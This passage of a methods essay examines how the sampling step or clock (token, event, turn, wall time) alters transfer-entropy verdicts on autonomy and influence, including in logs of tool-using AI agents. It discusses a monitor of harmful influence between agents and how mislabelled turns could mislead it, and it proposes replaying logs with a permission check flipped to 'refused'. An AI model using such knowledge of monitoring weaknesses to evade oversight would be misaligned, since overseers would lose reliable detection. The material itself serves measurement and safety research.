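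Y(t) = 1.2Y(t−1) − 0.8Y(t−2) + e(t),

with noise of variance 1, and let the detailed state X(t) consist of Y(t) and Y(t−1). At the full rate, X contains nothing that Y's own past lacks, so Y is dynamically independent. When the analyst keeps every second value, X still contains the Y value that the record of Y skips. The error variance is 2.86 from Y's recorded past and 2.44 from X's, so the TE from X to Y is 0.079 nats.

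Barnett and Seth stress that their measure gives the same result "no matter how the process is measured". This holds for a change of units or coordinates, but not for a change in the sampling interval.

Averaging can overturn even a verdict that satisfies the first-order condition. In the delayed-copy system, summing values in pairs creates a TE of 0.027 nats from the copy to the original. An nC that uses only the latest pair captures 0.012 nats of this. A verdict based on averaged data applies to the average, not to the underlying process. Studying the average may still be reasonable, since Barnett and Seth allow large-scale variables that combine values over time as well as across parts.

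| Verdict | Skip sampling | Averaging | Ever shorter steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inflow, with system and environment jointly first-order | Survives at every m | Can fail | Inflow per unit of time stays zero |
| No inflow, with longer memory | Can fail | Can fail | False inflow per unit of time should vanish |
| Dynamical independence | Survives if the detailed state is first-order and Y's present value is enough to predict Y | Can fail | Check TE per unit of time |
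| No flow bypasses the boundary | Can fail even in a first-order system | Can fail | False leak per unit of time vanishes if there are no fixed delays |
| Amount of autonomy (A*, Aₑ, G-autonomy) | Changes with m | Changes with block length | No finite limit for noisy continuous signals |

The last row covers G-autonomy because the prediction from both pasts becomes almost perfect as the step shrinks, while the prediction from the environment alone does not. Dividing by the step helps for the GC rate but not for the measures in this row, because they already grow as the step shrinks and dividing makes them grow even faster.

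### Is dependence on timescale a flaw?

One can argue that a claim about where an organism ends should be at least as stable across timescales as a claim about its mass. Sampling a cell less often doesn't make its membrane more porous. If the same system comes out as 0.1 per cent driven from outside at one sampling step and 70 per cent at another, the number depends on the recording as much as on the system. Worse, an analyst who wants a particular verdict can often get it by choosing the step.

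*A coarse-graining account of individuality* (Bourrat, 2023) offers a basis for the opposite view. It treats an individual as a grouping of parts that lets an observer discard detail and still predict what happens. The observer can predict by following every part and then summarising the result, or by summarising first and following only the group. If the two predictions differ by less than a chosen tolerance, the observer may treat the group as an individual.

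Bourrat illustrates this with three cells moving in directions of 240, 220 and 200 degrees, which a single group heading at 220 degrees describes fairly well. If the cells start together and each moves one cell length per step, the outer two drift from the group's predicted position by about 0.35 cell lengths per step. With a tolerance of five cell lengths, the group stops being a good description after 14 steps. The cells really do act as a unit for a while and then separate, so the change is not a measurement error.

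Bourrat therefore expects different groupings to work at different timescales, and suggests testing rival groupings over longer and shorter time steps. Measuring one trait is rarely enough, because separate cells that follow the same chemical gradient can look like one organism until the analyst examines how they respond to light. Krakauer and colleagues also allow individuals to nest inside one another, as organelles do in cells and cells in bodies, and there is little reason to expect one time step to suit every level.

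Both arguments have merit, but they concern different changes. Sampling less often usually both lengthens the prediction horizon and discards data. The analyst can separate these effects by keeping the full record and changing only the horizon.

In the leaking-boundary example, predicting the inside two steps ahead from the full record still gives a GC of 0.050 from the outside, given the boundary, which is almost exactly the value after skip sampling. The leak is therefore a correct result for two-step prediction, because the boundary's present value doesn't yet contain everything that will pass through it in that time. In the example of dynamical independence, the full record gives a TE of zero at two steps, so the 0.079 nats result entirely from discarding values.

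This supports Bourrat's view for boundaries and for groups whose parts drift apart. It gives less support to the idea that a system can be closed at a fine timescale and open at a slower one. In the linear case, a system with no inflow over one step has none at any horizon, so any inflow that appears in a slower record is an artifact of the recording. But a system that is open over a short horizon can be closed over a long one.

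An absolute amount of autonomy, such as an A* of 1.7 nats, has no meaning without the time step, and even with the step it may mainly measure memory.

### A robustness protocol

The following procedure tests a verdict before anyone relies on it.

1. **State the claim and its horizon.** Write down which variables belong to the system, the boundary and the environment, and how far ahead the claim applies in seconds or generations. "No inflow over the next 10 ms" is testable; "autonomous" alone is not.
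2. **Set a tolerance in advance.** Decide how much inflow or leakage would still count as negligible. A non-significant test isn't evidence of closure unless it could have detected a flow of that size, so report the upper end of the confidence interval.
3. **Check the record and the memory.** Find out whether the values are instantaneous readings or averages, and test whether older values of the system improve its prediction.
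4. **Vary the step.** Sweep the interval as described earlier, from the shortest available step to well beyond the system's memory, and calculate nC or TE, A* and G-autonomy at each step. Divide only the inflow by the step.
5. **Vary the horizon separately.** Keep the full record and predict further ahead, then compare the result with a thinned record at the same horizon. If both change the verdict in the same way, it depends on the horizon. If only thinning changes it, discard the verdict from the thinned record.
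6. **Look for false closure.** Report the zero-lag correlation and the system's self-prediction alongside every low inflow. If self-prediction is also close to zero, the step is probably too long to support a claim of autonomy.
7. **Compare like with like.** Rank systems at the same step in seconds, then again with each step set to the same fraction of that system's memory. A ranking that holds only in the first comparison probably reflects sluggishness.
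8. **Challenge the boundary.** Move one variable at a time across it and recalculate nC at each step. Then simulate a sealed boundary and a leaky one with the same memory and recording method, and check that the analysis can tell them apart.
9. **Report the range over which the verdict holds.** *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) does something similar for patterns in cellular automata. As it varies a parameter k, individuals appear, split and merge, and the range of k over which a split persists serves as a graded measure of individuality. For a recorded system, the equivalent is a statement such as "inflow stayed below the tolerance for horizons from 2 to 40 ms, and the boundary leaked beyond 15 ms".

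## Choosing a clock for AI agents that act through tool calls

A result that holds "for horizons from 2 to 40 ms" requires a time axis. An AI agent's log has several possible time axes, and the inferred direction of influence can reverse depending on which one is used. These agents are language models that act through tool calls, which are commands for other software to execute, such as running a web search or a program. The tool returns its output to the model, which then selects its next step.

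A typical log mixes very different durations. The model writes text in tokens (words or parts of words), each taking a few hundredths of a second or less. A file read can return within milliseconds, a test suite may run for minutes, and a request for human approval can wait for hours. The log has no entries during these waits.

### Four clocks

An analyst can define a time step as one token, one event (a message, call or reply), one turn (a call and its reply) or a fixed interval of wall-clock time.

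| Clock | What it makes visible | What it merges | What it dilutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The point in a message where a reply starts to matter | Short and long waits, which both take no steps | Flow in a few decisive words, spread over many predictable ones |
| Event | The order of calls and replies | Everything inside one message, and all waiting times | Flow in a few informative replies among many routine ones |
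| Turn | Whole exchanges | A call and its reply, so one direction becomes zero-lag correlation | Little, if each turn contains one exchange |
| Wall clock | Delays, idle periods and agents working at the same time | Events within the same interval | Any flow, if most intervals are empty |

An hour of waiting spans no steps on the token clock and 3,600 steps on a one-second wall clock. A long tool reply spans thousands of steps on the token clock and one on the event clock. The last ten steps therefore cover different histories on each clock, and transfer entropy conditioned on those steps measures a different quantity on each.

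### One exchange, two directions

The turn clock is the most convenient and the easiest to get wrong. In this constructed example, an agent and a tool take turns sending one bit, starting with the agent. Each returns the bit it just received with a 10 per cent chance of error, so they influence each other equally.

Suppose the software logs each turn as a call followed by its reply. Two copying steps separate the agent's last call from its next one, so predicting the next call from the last has an error rate of 18 per cent and leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty. The tool's last reply is only one copying step from the next call, so adding it cuts the uncertainty to 0.469 bits. TE from tool to agent is therefore 0.211 bits.

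In the other direction, the tool's next reply depends on the agent's call in the same turn. The agent's earlier calls add nothing to what the tool's last reply already shows, so TE from agent to tool is zero.

If the software instead starts each turn with the reply, the two values swap:

| How the analyst cuts the log | TE, tool to agent | TE, agent to tool |
|---|---|---|
| Turn = call, then reply | 0.211 | 0 |
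| Turn = reply, then call | 0 | 0.211 |
| Single events, predicting each side only when it acts | 0.211 | 0.211 |

The data are the same in all three rows. On the turn clock, the missing 0.211 bits become zero-lag correlation between the two halves of a turn. The event clock recovers both directions because it gives every message its own place in the order.

The analyst also has to condition on whose turn it is. A common shortcut is to carry each side's last bit forward until it acts again, so that both series have a value at every event. With one step of history and no record of whose turn it is, TE falls to 0.079 bits per event in each direction. The correct value is 0.106 bits per event, half of 0.211, because each side acts at every second event.

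Sampling by wall clock can accidentally reproduce the turn problem. Suppose the tool replies 2 seconds after each call, and the agent calls again 8 seconds after the reply. An analyst who reads the latest bit from each side every 10 seconds gets the first row of the table if the readings fall between a reply and the next call, and the second row if they fall between a call and its reply. If the starting time is random, the first case has an 80 per cent chance and the second has a 20 per cent chance. Reading every 20 seconds has the same problem and also reduces the surviving flow to 0.074 bits.

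### Delays, parallel calls and polling

Tools take varying amounts of time to reply, and the event clock does not record these delays. This is harmless if only the content of a reply matters. If the timing also matters, the analyst needs the event-based transfer entropy rate of Spinney and colleagues.

But in a strict exchange of calls and replies, a TE rate mostly measures the protocol. Suppose the waits in the last example are exponentially distributed with the same means, 2 and 8 seconds. If we ignore content, call times provide 2.23 bits about the time of each reply, while reply times provide 0.23 bits about the time of each call. The difference is exactly 2 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 8/2. It reflects only that the tool responds four times as fast, not that the agent dominates the tool.

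Event-based rates are more useful when one process can change *when* another acts, such as when an alert interrupts an agent or two agents edit the same project without taking turns. If each reply comes only after its call, it is better to analyse content on the event clock and report the delays separately.

Suppose an agent sends the same random bit to two databases in parallel, and each returns it with an independent 10 per cent chance of error. On the event clock, the transfer entropy from the faster reply to the slower one is 0.32 bits, although neither database influences the other. Conditioning on the call reduces it to zero. The analyst should therefore match each reply to its call by its identifier and treat calls sent together as one event with several parts, because the order in which their replies arrive reflects speed rather than influence.

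Polling means asking repeatedly whether a job has finished. If nineteen of every twenty replies are a predictable "still running", an average of 0.211 bits per reply falls to about 0.011. Merging the repeated replies solves this, as long as the analyst records how long the wait lasted.

The polling interval is also a sampling interval. An agent that checks two jobs every five minutes can't tell which finished first if both finish between the same two checks, and the log lists them in the order the agent checked them. If the jobs record their own finishing times, the analyst should use those times. If the question is whether one job triggers the other, the analyst should use them with an event-based rate.

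### What belongs to the agent's own past

TE conditions on the target's own past, which is hard to define for an agent. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of agent environments, defines an agent's history as all its previous observations, actions and rewards, which is a sensible description of what the agent uses to choose an action. But this history already contains the tool's replies, so it can't serve as the agent's own past in TE. In the bit example, conditioning on the full transcript leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the next call whether or not the tool's record is added, so TE from the tool is zero by construction.

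The agent's past should therefore include only what the agent wrote. Even then, TE can miss the tool's influence on a call, because agents often repeat a reply before acting on it. Suppose the agent first writes down the tool's bit exactly and then makes its call, with the usual 10 per cent error. On the token clock, TE from the tool is 0.469 bits at the repeated bit and zero at the call, because the agent's text already contains the bit. An analyst who examined only the calls, but conditioned on all the agent's text, would conclude that the tool had no influence on them. Treating the text and the call as one response to the reply avoids this mistake.

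Files raise the opposite problem. Agents save notes in them because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Suppose an agent writes a random bit to a file, loses it from the context window, then reads it back and acts on it with a 10 per cent chance of error. If the agent's past is defined as only the current window, TE from the file tool to the agent is 0.531 bits. If that past also includes what the agent wrote earlier, TE is zero. The definition therefore determines whether the analysis treats the file as the agent's own memory or as a source of outside instructions.

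It is reasonable to treat a file that only the agent writes as part of the agent, and a file that others can edit as a separate process. No event-based rate can settle this, because the question is which variables belong to the system. Compaction, the automatic summarizing of old text, needs similar care. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) explain in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* that detecting a lost or altered message requires records of both what the sender emitted and what the receiver got.

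An agent's state is easier to record in full than that of a brain or an economy. An ordinary language model with fixed weights carries only its input text from one response to the next, so the exact prompt, together with any files, can record its full state. Consistent with this, *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) ran groups of agents for ten steps and found that coupling between them seemed to depend only on the current prompt. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) treats TE limited to the context window as the practical version of directed information over the whole history. Saving every prompt as sent avoids much of the hidden memory that makes skip sampling dangerous.

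### Studies that use rounds

No published study appears to have estimated information flow between language-model agents on one clock and then repeated the analysis on another, so the existing results have to be judged by study design.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the group tries to make the sum match a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses. They learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. The main experiment ran 600 groups using GPT-4.1, divided equally among three conditions: plain instructions, instructions with an assigned personality, and a personality plus advice to think about what the others might do.

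The clock is the round, and the lag is one round. Riedl measured synergy, the information about the future that agents provide only jointly, rather than TE between individual agents. About 32 per cent of groups showed significant synergy between pairs of agents. A second test compared the group's current error with the individual guesses as predictors of the group's next error. Only 3.5 per cent of groups were significant at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance, although tests pooled across groups were highly significant. Three agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's next error only when agents were advised to think about others.

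The round is a natural clock for this game. All agents guess at once and receive feedback only between rounds, so no agent can respond within a step and the turn-boundary problem doesn't arise. A coarser clock could change the results. Groups often alternate between too high and too low. If they did so perfectly, the direction of each error would provide 1 bit about the direction of the next. Keeping only every second round would make the direction look constant and reduce this information to zero, even though the full record would still be enough to predict the direction two rounds ahead perfectly.

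Riedl's robustness checks instead vary the length of the record. When the analysis stopped at round 10, the second test was significant only for groups advised to think about others (p = 0.028). The length of the record also depends on performance, because groups stop playing once they succeed, and about 23 per cent finished before round 10.

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models* (2026) also uses rounds. It measures an agent's influence by how far its neighbours move in one round in the direction the agent moved the round before, compared with randomly rewired networks. The paper describes this as association, not causation. The measure would not count an influence that took two rounds to arrive.

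### Studies that use messages and turns

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) measures TE between speakers with a language model. The model predicts each message twice, once with access to the other speaker's recent messages and once with that access blocked. The difference in log-probability, divided by the number of tokens, gives TE in bits per token. Each message is predicted from the messages before it, so the method uses an event clock in which each step is assigned to a speaker.

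They applied it to 3,000 model-written dialogues of 20 turns. The prompt made each speaker either flexible or rigid, and they alternated who spoke first to control for turn order. In mixed pairs, TE was 0.51 bits per token from the flexible speaker to the rigid one and 0.45 in the other direction. In 300 human conversations about donating to charity, TE was 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction.

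The second result is much more likely to hold when the clock changes from tokens to messages. It would reverse in bits per message only if the persuaders' messages were about 34 times as long as the replies. In the model-written dialogues, a length difference of about 14 per cent would cancel the asymmetry. Goodall and colleagues also tried histories of 1 to 25 turns for the charity data and chose 16, but this varies the memory, not the clock.

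Blocking access to the source doesn't remove it completely, because the transcript problem also occurs inside the model used for measurement. That model processed the target's earlier messages while the source was still visible, so its representations of those messages can carry traces of the source.

Hafez and colleagues come closest to handling the turn boundary directly. They note that one alternating log gives two records, offset by half a turn, and analyse both. They divide TE by the uncertainty that remains once the target's previous message is known. In the bit example, the result would be 0.31 in each direction.

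One study assigned each message to one of two to four categories based on its meaning, and analysed 58 conversations between one person and AI assistants, eight conversations between models and 2,171 games between people. In 24 of the 58 conversations, each side's messages significantly predicted the other's. In 20 of those 24, the person's messages predicted the assistant's next message better than the assistant's predicted the person's. Because only one person was involved, this result is weak evidence about people and models in general.

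Replacing each message with one from another turn, while keeping the surrounding messages fixed, removed a median of 87 to 92 per cent of the measured flow, so the result depends on how the messages were actually paired. It may still depend on the clock, because the measure conditions on only one previous message and a model can respond to much older ones. In the study's simulations, the test found a moderate effect more often in longer records, rising from 24 per cent of records with 40 exchanges to 84 per cent of records with 250.

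*CASPIAN*, a system by Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), monitors groups of agents for harmful influence spreading between them. It calculates a form of conditional TE for messages, shared memory, tool use and execution data such as delays and errors. Its clock is the turn, which averaged 13 to 30 seconds in their tests. If several events of one kind link the same two agents within a turn, the system averages them.

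The measure uses source and target signals from the same turn, so it captures dependence that ordinary TE leaves out. Its direction is set by the sender and receiver named in the log, not by the calculation. In the bit example with call-then-reply turns, a formula of this type gives 0.211 bits from each call to its reply, and 0.333 bits from the reply to the preceding call if the roles are swapped. A missing or wrong label could therefore produce a larger flow in the wrong direction. On an event clock, the labels could be checked against the order of events.

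Measuring two quantities at different points in a turn can also make one appear to lead the other. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) reports that agreement in the models' internal representations lags behind agreement in what they write. A one-turn lag would be convincing only if it remained after the researchers measured both at the same token.

### Steps ahead and tokens within a model

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures flow from an agent to its environment as the information that an action gives about a later state once the current state is known. The later state is a random number of steps ahead. A discount factor γ sets the average horizon, which is nine steps when γ = 0.9.

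In simple text games, the estimator's results had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values. It was then applied to web browsing and tool use. In the bit example, a call provides 0.211 bits about the next reply, 0.074 about the one after and 0.029 about the third. An agent's step may be one click or a whole program, so the same γ can mean seconds for one agent and an hour for another. Comparing agents by this measure is therefore fair only if their steps do similar amounts of work, or if the analyst also compares them over equal times.

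*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), by Riedl and Rosas, describes work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that uses a token clock, recording the activity of a model's internal components at each token. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers in several families of models, and disabling the most synergistic components did the most damage on complex tasks. The result held for two kinds of component. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine the choice of parts, target or timescale, and recommend robustness checks. Averaging activity over a sentence or a whole message would test whether the result depends on the choice of clock.

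### Replaying a log with one reply changed

An analyst can restore an agent to an earlier point, change what a tool returned and see what the agent does next. This test is rarely possible with a brain or an economy.

In the bit example, flipping a reply changes the chance that the next call is a 1 from 90 to 10 per cent, or the reverse. If the analyst sets the reply by tossing a coin, it provides 0.531 bits about the next call, while the TE is 0.211 bits. TE is lower because the agent's last call already predicts most of the replies. The two numbers measure different things, which is consistent with Lizier and Prokopenko's distinction between information transfer and causal effect.

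The difference matters most for replies that hardly vary. If a permission check has returned "allowed" in every logged run, transfer entropy from the check to the agent is zero, whether or not the agent would obey a refusal. Replaying the log with the reply changed to "refused" shows whether it would.

1. **Restore the state before the reply.** This includes the exact prompt, the files, the model version and its settings. Any later text in which the agent quotes the reply must go.
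2. **Change one fact** and keep the format and length of the reply. An obviously broken reply would test how the agent handles errors.
3. **Run the original too.** Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single different action proves nothing. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in how often the agent takes some action requires about 390 replays of each version, for an 80 per cent chance of success.
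4. **Include a reworded reply with the same meaning.** If it changes the agent's actions as much as the altered fact does, the agent is responding to the wording.
5. **Compare the next action first.** After that, the logged replies may no longer fit what the agent is doing, so a longer replay needs a working copy of the tools, isolated from real systems.

To test whether the agent's calls affect the tool, the analyst changes a call and runs it on a copy of the tool. Delaying a reply without changing its content tests whether the reply's timing affects the agent.

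*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses related interventions on debates between models, deleting a peer's message or blocking the model's attention to it, then measuring how much of the peer's influence disappears. Deletion works less well for tool calls, because a missing reply is itself unusual. The swaps by Hafez and colleagues change how messages are paired in a finished record, so they don't show what the other side would have written in response.

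### A procedure for agent logs

1. **State the question and its horizon.** "Does the search result affect the next call?" suggests the event clock. "Does the agent react within a minute?" requires wall-clock time.
2. **Save the raw order.** Record when each call starts, when its reply arrives and when the model receives it, with an identifier that links them. Save every prompt as sent.
3. **Draw the boundary.** Decide whether notes, summaries and shared files belong to the agent, and leave tool output out of the agent's own past.
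4. **Start with the event clock** and predict each side only when it acts. Group parallel calls and merge uninformative polls.
5. **Move the turn boundary.** If the study must use turns, calculate TE with the call first and again with the reply first, and report the zero-lag correlation. If the direction swaps, discard the directional claim.
6. **Repeat on a second clock** that suits the question. Use event-based rates when timing carries information, and give totals per message and per second as well as per token.
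7. **Use many runs of the same task.** Agents often plan, then act, then check their work, so the statistics change during a run. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns in its title about shuffling such data to test significance. Swapping the source's record between runs at the same stage of the task is usually safer.
8. **Replay the decisive replies**, including some that had almost no TE because they never varied.
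9. **Apply the robustness protocol to any claim of autonomy.** An agent that ignores its tools for ten tokens may depend on them completely over ten calls.
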